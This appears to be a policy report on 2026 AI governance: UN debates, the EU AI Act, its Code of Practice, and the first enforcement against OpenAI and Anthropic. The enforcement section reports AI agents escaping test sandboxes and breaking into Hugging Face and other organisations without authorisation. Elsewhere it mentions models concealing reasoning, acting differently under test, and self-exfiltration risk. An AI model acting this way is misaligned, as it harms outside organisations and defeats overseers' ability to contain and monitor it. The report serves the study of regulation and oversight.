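Sam Altman agreed on the need for incident reporting and asked for common standards to measure what models can do and how risky they are. He wanted secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could warn each other of new vulnerabilities. He also said companies should not build a system unless they can give strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later, but none of its main clauses contains this condition.

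Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) also quotes Altman as saying that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". The principle is fair, but without rules the labs keep making those decisions.

Dario Amodei's proposals came closest to a plan for negotiators. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. States would also need ways to assess frontier models and to verify that others were keeping their commitments. He also asked for global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and for a system to notify other countries of incidents that affect global security. The biological weapons ban would be relatively easy to agree on, since most states have already renounced such weapons by treaty. Verification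 would be much harder, because companies and governments would have to give outsiders access to systems they regard as commercial or military secrets.

Clément Delangue, whose company, Hugging Face, was the victim of the July attack, drew a different lesson from it. He saw the main danger in the "asymmetry of powerful AI" between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He therefore proposed more openness, including a duty to share the full record of what an agent did in an incident, and wider use of open-source AI. He also cautioned against basing decisions on frightening science-fiction imagery. Hugging Face hosts open models and gains from their spread, but a full record would help investigators whether the model was open or closed.

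The governments disagreed more than the guests did. Barrot said AI capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and urged states to write common rules within the UN, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). Britain's foreign secretary wanted AI companies to be transparent and governments to be better prepared for accidents. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Garseedah Brown II, argued that the Council should not wait for a collapse before organising collective defences, but warned against regulating too much as well as too little.

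Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said rapid progress was no reason to pause, and that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned of major powers using their lead in AI to pursue "digital hegemony". He wanted more open-source cooperation and public oversight of technology companies, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

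Russia's position is harder to classify. Its deputy ambassador agreed that human control over AI comes first, but said that each state should choose its own controls and that international dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus. Russia can therefore support a large role for the UN as a meeting place and still refuse any UN rule it dislikes.

The briefing produced statements and proposals, and none of the accounts of it mentions a resolution. A binding decision would have needed nine votes and no veto, and after Kratsios's speech the United States could be expected to veto anything resembling global regulation. Washington does not oppose every agreement, however. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow deal between the United States and China on AI incidents as a development of the same period. The United States seems to object more to multilateral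 institutions that could constrain its companies than to talking with a rival about accidents.

France still gained something by holding the meeting in the Council, which, unlike the Dialogue, can consider civilian and military uses of AI together. French diplomats argued that AI makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The Council's members returned to AI on 24 November, this time mainly to discuss drones and AI in armed conflict, and Guterres told them that "killer robots must have no place in our future", as Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported.

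### The Second Committee vote

That same week the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it. The UN's press release gives 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), while the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) gives 42. The difference does not affect the result, because the UN counts only votes for and against when calculating a majority. Supporters cast 58 percent of those votes but made up only about two-fifths of the UN's 193 members.

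The 13-paragraph draft is mild. The Assembly would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and would address support for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. The Assembly would also state that human rights and fundamental freedoms must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. Resolution 78/265, the American-led text of 2024, contains almost the same sentence. Neither EconoTimes nor Kommersant describes any clause on testing frontier models, reporting incidents or preventing loss of control.

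The opponents' reasons had little to do with safety. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy (probably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact) before governments had begun to discuss its substance. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

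Russia denied that the draft would duplicate existing work. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, accused Western states of using tricks to delay important decisions, and said the draft's supporters wanted a digital future not dictated by a few countries and corporations. Mexico shared the Western states' procedural worry. It voted for the draft but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. The draft's sponsorship must also have mattered to European governments, which would have found it awkward to follow Russia and North Korea on almost any subject.

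Several of the states that voted no had asked in September for more UN action on frontier AI. Norway had launched the Call, and Canada and Australia had signed it. A state can consistently want the UN to do more about safety and oppose this draft, which would have done almost nothing about it. But a government that was not involved in the Call may think the Western states support the UN's role only when they write the text.

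China's stated policy is close to the draft's main idea. Mills (2026) reports in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* that in October China published *Global Governance: Xiong'an Vision*, which favours AI regulation centred on the UN and more open-source cooperation for developing countries. Mills connects the document's appeal to a finding by an earlier UN advisory body that 118 of the 193 member states, most of them in the global South, took part in none of seven major initiatives on AI governance. Those countries have a vote only at the UN, so a call to centre AI governance there attracts them whatever they think about frontier risk.

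Having a vote does not guarantee that poorer countries can take part. Zambia abstained because there was no secure funding for them to participate meaningfully in the second Global Dialogue. Cuba, on the other side of the argument, said developing countries must help set the rules as well as use the technology.

The draft was due to go to the full Assembly in December. The same states vote there, so the result would differ only if some of them changed their minds. If the Assembly adopts the draft, it will still be a recommendation, and 57 states, including the United States, opposed it in committee.

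## The EU AI Act: the binding rules and their link to international norms

UN resolutions on AI only make recommendations, whereas the AI Act allows the European Commission to demand documents from a developer, test its models, order a model off the European market and impose a fine. The duties for providers, the companies that develop models and offer them under their own names, have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they had on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

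The EU amended the Act just before enforcement began. The amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July, three days after its publication, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It is part of the loosening of digital rules that von der Leyen's critics complained about, but it hardly touches frontier models. It mainly gives companies 12 to 16 more months to comply with the rules on high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or grades exams. Lawmakers withdrew nothing already in force, according to an independent guide to the changes, also titled *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission's consolidated text of the Act, which marks amended passages, shows none in the articles on classifying frontier models or fining their providers.

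### Which models and companies the rules cover

A general-purpose model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the official text as of 27 July 2026. The Act presumes such capabilities once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps on decimal numbers.

A common way to estimate training computation is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. A model with twice the parameters and the same data needs about 1.8 × 10^25 operations and is subject to the stricter rules.

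The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. It may act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts separate from the UN Scientific Panel. It weighs criteria in an annex to the Act, including the model's size, benchmark results and number of business users. The Commission needs this power because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing. For the same reason, it can adjust the threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are technical amendments that Parliament and the Council can block but do not have to negotiate.

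Article 52, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, requires providers to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training has finished. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model. A provider can contest the presumption by using the model's capabilities to show that it presents no systemic risk despite its training computation, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

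The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (amended text in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It does not apply to AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the EU's regulator, like the UN's Global Dialogue, deals only with civilian AI.

### What providers must do

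All providers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. They must also inform the companies that build products on their models. These duties, set out in Article 53, are mostly about openness.

Article 55 sets out the safety duties, which apply only to models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it comes from the abilities of the most powerful models and could do widespread damage. Providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) lists examples of systemic risks, including problems of control over autonomous models and easier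 development of chemical or biological weapons. Almost two years before Norway and Finland launched the Call, the Commission thus already counted loss of control among the risks that providers must manage.

Providers assess their own risks and can release a model without a licence or other approval from the Commission, which checks afterwards whether the assessment was good enough. The Commission's demand in September that companies prove their safety, which The Jerusalem Post reported, therefore overstates the law on frontier models. Under the licensing that Yoshua Bengio proposed to the Security Council, the check would come before release.

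### From a question to a fine

*Article 88*, as reproduced by Springlex, gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce these duties, so a frontier developer faces one regulator instead of 27. National authorities can ask the Commission to step in, and so can companies that have built an AI system on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) introduced a form for these companies two days before the enforcement powers took effect.

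| Power | What the Commission can do | When it can do so |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information by a deadline | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with its own staff or outside experts | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| Measures (Article 93) | Tell the provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | When necessary and appropriate |
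| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission does not have to take every step in this process, which campaigners call an escalation ladder. It can impose a fine for a misleading answer to its first question or for a refusal to give access to a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 93*, it can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", but the clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition.

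Procedural rules partly determine how deep an evaluation can go. A draft of these rules would let the Commission inspect a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, according to MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. That access would go well beyond questioning a model through the interface customers use.

The AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it demands any measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision and close the matter. This is the most direct way for a voluntary promise to become legally binding. If OpenAI or Anthropic repeated its Paris promise on shutdown mechanisms in a structured dialogue, the Commission could turn it into an obligation for that company.

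For a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion, the fine can reach 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is the fixed €15 million, because 3% of their turnover is less than that. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could therefore face a fine of 15% of its turnover. These amounts are maximums, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. For practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring, fines can reach 7% of turnover.

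Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings with the provider and hear the provider's reply. The provider can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*.

### The Code of Practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not describe an adequate assessment. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies that detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

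Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company must comply with Articles 53 and 55 whether or not it signs. A signatory can show that it complies by following the Code. A company that has not signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing alone does not show compliance, since a company can sign and then fail to do what the Code describes.

A harmonised standard would give providers stronger protection than the Code does. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to them in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard is then presumed to meet the duties it covers, and anyone who disputes the company's compliance has to overcome this "presumption of conformity". A signatory of the Code has no such presumption and must show that it complies, although it helps that the Commission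 and the member states' AI Board have judged the Code adequate. Providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard exists. The Commission's first request for AI standards, in 2023, concerned high-risk systems rather than general-purpose models.

Article 101 requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, without specifying whether they should raise or lower the fine. A company that had followed the Code in good faith could expect a smaller fine, but the Commission could also treat a broken commitment as evidence that the company knew what it should have done.

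More than two dozen companies were on the Commission's August 2025 list of signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere and Domyn. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list.

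Google and xAI did not sign the Paris Declaration, but this matters less in Europe because both accepted the safety chapter of the Code. Meta accepted neither text but must still comply with the Act for any model it places on the EU market.

### How international norms can enter EU law

The Code is also the easiest way for international norms to enter the EU's system. *Article 56*, as reproduced by RGPD, requires the AI Office to encourage codes of practice "taking into account international approaches". The European Commission's *Recital 116*, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, extends this to later reviews and adaptations of the codes. The AI Office must therefore consider what governments agree elsewhere, but may reject it.

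The Code already incorporates one international norm. Its signatories commit to a safety and security framework like the ones that companies promised in Seoul in 2024, but much more detailed. If a company made the loose promise in Seoul and then signed the Code, a regulator now reads its framework and can ask why the company has not followed it. The next version of the Code could also include the common evaluation framework that the Paris signatories promised, once that framework exists.

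A shared testing method could mean more work for providers even if neither the Act nor the Code changed. Article 55 requires them to evaluate models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. If evaluators in several countries agreed on one method for testing whether a model can escape its test environment, the Commission could argue that a provider using a weaker method no longer met this requirement.

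Working through standards bodies is slower but gives a firmer result. Experts from the United States, China and Europe help write AI standards at international organisations such as ISO, and European bodies can adopt these as European standards. If the Commission then accepted one as a harmonised standard under the Act, companies that followed it would gain the presumption of conformity. But the experts who write a standard decide how strict it is, and companies supply many of them.

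If governments agreed on the capability thresholds that the Call left unspecified, the Commission could also use its power over thresholds to add them to the indicators by which it classifies models.

None of these routes lets the Commission create a duty that Parliament and the Council did not enact. An international norm can make terms such as "evaluate" or "assess and mitigate" more precise, but no article in the Act provides a basis for a general slowdown in development, such as the one Dario Amodei called for in September.

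The AI Act can also influence practices and laws outside the EU. Foreign companies that adapt their practices to the EU market may find it cheaper to apply them everywhere, and foreign lawmakers can copy the Act's text. California's 2025 law on frontier AI and South Korea's AI Basic Act both single out the largest models by training computation, as the AI Act does, but their threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which predates the EU's final agreement on the Act, so the EU cannot take credit for the idea of a computation threshold. Regulators in several places seem to have borrowed from one another.

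### The first enforcement case

The break-ins of summer 2026 were the AI Act's first real test. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that more than 700 of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's controls during cybersecurity evaluations in July. They entered Hugging Face through a previously unknown software flaw, ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. By 1 October, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

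Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs in which models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, Faisal reports. It halted all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July and notified the affected organisations four days later. By September it had disclosed a fourth, separate incident. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. At that rate, a developer could run thousands of tests, see nothing wrong and still have a serious problem.

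The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia about their safety and security measures and how they train their models, according to Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The requests do not accuse the companies of wrongdoing, and most of the recipients had nothing to do with the break-ins.

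OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily. The AI Office found them insufficient and sent the two companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests to developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Five days earlier, she had told the Act's scientific panel that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The events of July had shown that models at two of the companies could break out.

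In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, a broader problem than the summer's incidents. A model that conceals its reasoning, or behaves differently when it suspects a test, makes every other safety measure less reliable.

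By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson would say only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

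### Whether the Act reaches a model under test

Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers testing. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this question as the central difficulty of the case.

On the narrow reading, the Act does not cover a prototype that has never left the laboratory. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exclusion, so such a prototype falls under both. Lawmakers had a sensible reason for the exclusion. They wanted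 researchers to be able to experiment without first satisfying a regulator, and tests designed to reveal dangerous behaviour will sometimes find it.

Commission officials read the Act more broadly. According to Faisal, they argue that the research exclusion no longer protects the developer once an escaped agent causes harm outside the laboratory, for instance to Hugging Face's users in the EU. In Stanciuc's version of their argument, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

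The argument from effects is the weaker of the two because Article 2(8) depends on the timing and type of an activity, not its consequences. The provision's last sentence gives the Commission some support, since it says the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". The agents did reach the real world, but the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of an AI system outside the laboratory to gather data, and neither company meant to run one.

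The argument about risk assessment has better support in the text. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of a model as well as from its release or use. The word "development" would add little if the duties began only on release. The two-week notification rule also supports the argument, since a provider may have to report a model before finishing its training. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and later versions that the provider builds from that run as the same model. On that view, the Act covers an unreleased version of a model already on sale in Europe. The guidelines show how the Commission will argue, but they do not bind the courts.

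Whether the Act applies may depend on the model. Anthropic's three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal test model. If Anthropic tested the first two after making them available in the EU, the exclusion for work before release would not apply to those tests. It is harder to decide whether the exclusion covers the internal model. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This is some evidence that the Act applies, though a cautious legal department might report an incident without accepting that it had to.

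Timing could also be an obstacle, because the power to fine began on 2 August, after Anthropic's three incidents and the attack on Hugging Face. The duties already applied when these happened, but EU law generally bars penalties that did not exist at the time of the conduct. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining a company over a failure that continued after 2 August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that it never corrected, or over an incomplete answer to one of the Commission's requests.

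If the narrow reading prevails, the break-ins would still be unlawful, because Article 2(8) requires pre-release work to comply with other EU law and unauthorised access to computer systems is a crime throughout the EU. But the AI Office would have no authority over tests of models that are not yet for sale. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes pre-release evaluation as one of the powers that took effect on 2 August. Whether the Commission has that power depends on this dispute. The Paris signatories' shutdown promise explicitly covers training and internal use, so the voluntary text may reach further than the law on this point.

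### Speed and staff

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Information requests had gone to more than 30 companies, so the unit had about one person for each. Across the whole AI Office, 40 of 140 staff worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A single frontier developer can assign more people than that to one model.

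Small numbers matter more because the system relies on providers' reports about themselves. According to Uuk's summary of their November letter to EU leaders, civil-society groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to check claims about training computation and test results, and to follow up its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary.

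Virkkunen has answered doubts about the law by saying the existing rules are perfectly adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Before the powers took effect, she stressed that from August companies would have to answer requests and, where necessary, open their models to the Commission. The Commission sent its first requests within four weeks of gaining the power to do so, and it can appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations. But adequate powers don't resolve the complaint about staff. Outside experts help only if enough of them are free of ties to the companies, and the AI Office still needs people who can judge the experts' work.

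The Commission's record with other digital laws suggests that the cases could take a long time. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. Frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. If a decision on the Hugging Face attack took as long, the agents involved would probably be obsolete by then, although the company might still contain and test its models in the same way.

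The EU's late access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which critics also cite, is poor evidence of slow enforcement. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received the model three months after Anthropic's selected partners. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, and it had to wait for the company to offer access, which the AI Office no longer has to do.

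## Human control and independent testing

The Commission can order a developer to open a model for inspection, but its inspectors also need to know what the developer should have done. Both international texts of 2026 partly cover this. For frontier models, the EU's rules cover testing in far more detail than either text, but they are less explicit than the Paris Declaration about switching a model off.

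### Three meanings of human control

In the Call, published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the leaders write that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". They do not define any of these terms. "Human control" can mean that a person approves each action before the system takes it, as when a coding assistant asks permission to delete a file. It can also mean that the system acts alone but a person can stop it, or that a public authority can order the company to stop, regardless of what the company's staff want.

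| Meaning | The Call | Paris Declaration | AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required only for certain uses of biometric identification |
| A person can stop the system | Implied by "control" | Developers promise shutdown mechanisms | "Stop" function for high-risk systems; loss of control is a risk to assess for frontier models |
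| An authority can stop the company | Not requested; a new institution could convene states | Authorities oversee compliance with any standards they have set | Commission can keep a model off the EU market |

It makes more sense to require human approval for a few consequential steps, such as connecting a test environment to the internet, than for every action, which would not work for the agents that alarmed governments in 2026. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 17,600 actions over five days, or one every 25 seconds, day and night. Anyone who had to approve them all would soon be approving them without reading them.

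*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but it does not cover frontier models as such. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border and asylum authorities.

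A company that builds a frontier model into a high-risk system will have to meet these requirements from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*. A general-purpose coding agent would not normally be in either group.

### What the shutdown promise requires

In the Paris text, published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". To do this properly, a developer would need to know everywhere the model is running and have a way to shut it down that the model cannot block. It would also need staff with the authority to shut it down at night or halfway through an expensive training run.

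The signatories promised to have a mechanism for measures such as "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns", but they did not promise to use it. They set no time limit for a shutdown and named no event that would oblige a company to carry one out. Because restrictions are among the examples, a developer could argue that limiting a model's access to tools is enough. The mechanism also helps only if somebody notices the problem, and OpenAI's agents kept up their attack for five days.

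Neither text gives a public authority the power to stop a company, but the EU can block sales. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted on 20 July, lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the Commission must make an initial finding, on the evidence so far, that the provider has broken the Act.

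A company might challenge such an order by arguing that the Commission wrote this power into its own procedural rules and that the Act's article on measures does not mention interim orders. Even a valid order would probably not stop the company from training the model in California.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

The Code requires signatories to assess loss of control for every model with systemic risk, however unlikely they think it is, but does not require a shutdown switch. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The other three risks that signatories must assess for every such model are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

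Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that policymakers must act without a usable, shared definition of loss of control. The Code's definition partly addresses this problem, but it does not distinguish degrees. It could cover both a model that sometimes ignores an instruction to stop and one that has copied itself onto servers nobody can find. Apollo has proposed classifying loss of control by degree, which would help a regulator decide which failures call for an emergency response.

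Under the Code, a company first writes scenarios of how people could lose control of the model. It then tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It compares the results with risk tiers, which are limits it defined in advance, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company also adds a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail.

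If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with developing, selling or using the model until it has reduced the risk and assessed it again. The Code is stricter here than the Paris promise because it specifies when a company must stop. But the company sets its own risk tiers. It must justify them to the AI Office and explain whether governments influence its decision to proceed, though it may answer that they don't.

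Signatories must also protect themselves against their own models. The Code's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. Signatories have to run models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, to reduce the risk that a model copies its own weights elsewhere. OpenAI's agents began the July attack by breaking out of their test environments, which showed the weakness of this safeguard.

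### Who does the testing

Developers, independent evaluators and governments all test AI models. The developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a good result. An independent evaluator has less at stake but usually depends on the developer for access. A government can compel access if the law allows it, but it needs staff who can use that access. In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit, which had 36 a year later.

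The Call's signatories want both mandatory testing and independent evaluation. The Paris developers promised to support outside evaluation only "as appropriate". In another clause of the declaration, however, they promised without that qualification to comply with any safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A government that wants a firm commitment to outside testing from OpenAI or Anthropic can therefore strengthen its position by adopting a safety standard.

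EU law makes testing compulsory but lets companies do it themselves. *Article 55* of the AI Act, as published by activeMind.legal, requires evaluations that include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that models should be evaluated, particularly before they first go on the market, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". The AI Act thus contains the same phrase that weakens the Paris clause.

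The Code largely closes this gap for its signatories. They must use qualified outside evaluators in addition to their own teams, with two exceptions. The first is for a model that is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. This should rarely apply to frontier models, because the new model must score no higher than the older one on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that do not add to the risk. The second is for a company that searched early and found nobody qualified, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. The company must then treat the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office.

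The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) applies these rules in a comparison of eight developers, including non-signatories such as Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba.

Independence is hard to define. Under the Code, an outside evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer, but the Code does not specify how much paid work makes an evaluator dependent. Evaluators need an income, and developers are their obvious customers. When the Commission appoints its own experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

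### What access an evaluator needs

An evaluator who can only type questions and read answers is doing *black-box* testing. This shows what an ordinary customer could get the model to do, but it can miss abilities that the model does not display. Evaluators can learn more from other kinds of access:

| Access | What the evaluator can learn |
|---|---|
| The model's written reasoning, or chain of thought | How it appears to reach an answer, and whether it mentions being tested |
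| A version with few or no safeguards | What the model can do when it does not refuse |
| Raw output scores (logits) | Which other answers the model came close to giving |
| Internal signals (activations and gradients) | Signs of abilities or tendencies that its answers do not reveal |
| Training data and earlier test results | Whether the model has already seen the test questions |

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, argue that evaluators need to understand a model's internals to uncover hidden risks. Deeper access also creates a security problem, because each additional person with access to a model's weights is another way they could be stolen. Developers therefore have legitimate security concerns, but they can also use those concerns as a convenient reason to refuse access.

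*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time, which makes their results less reliable. It also criticises the Code for calling for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice.

The criticism is mostly fair. The Code lists most of the kinds of access in the table, but the developer grants them "as appropriate". The Code is more specific about time, giving 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. The developer must also describe to the AI Office what access it gave, so the regulator can at least see when an evaluator had very little.

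The Code's rules for the period after release are stricter. Signatories must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to their most capable released models and to the versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already accepted as safe. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of the findings by at most 30 business days. They also may not train their models on the evaluators' tests without permission, which matters because a model trained on a test will score well on it whether or not the model is safe.

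Government testers can get the most access. When the Commission evaluates a model under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the July rules let it demand every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs of what the Commission's testers do, so that the company cannot see the test questions and prepare the model for them. But the Act does not require routine government testing before every release.

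### Making tests comparable between countries

The Paris signatories want evaluation methods and results to be easier to compare, and they name the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science as one body that could help. Nine countries and the EU launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founders included the United States, which signed neither the Call nor the Paris Declaration, and Kenya, which is in one of the regions where the Call's signatories want countries to have access to trusted evaluation.

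The network's members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model, partly to find out how much differences in method or language change the result. This is useful groundwork because if two institutes get different scores for the same model, regulators cannot tell whether two developers' good results mean the same thing.

The network cannot make a company hand over a model, but its findings can affect what companies do in Europe. The Code requires signatories to consider relevant information from initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, and the drafters gave the network, under its old name, as an example. If the AI Office endorsed the network, and the network published evidence of a new kind of risk, signatories would have to consider that risk in their assessments.

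### A model that never leaves the company

If a developer trains a model and uses it every day to write code and run experiments but never sells it, the Paris shutdown promise covers that model, while the Call's request for testing before deployment does not. The Paris developers also promised to disclose a model's capabilities and known risks, with no explicit exception for unreleased models, but they did not say to whom.

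The AI Act's position is unclear. This model is doing regular work, so the question differs from the one about escaped test models. Recital 97, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they go on the market.

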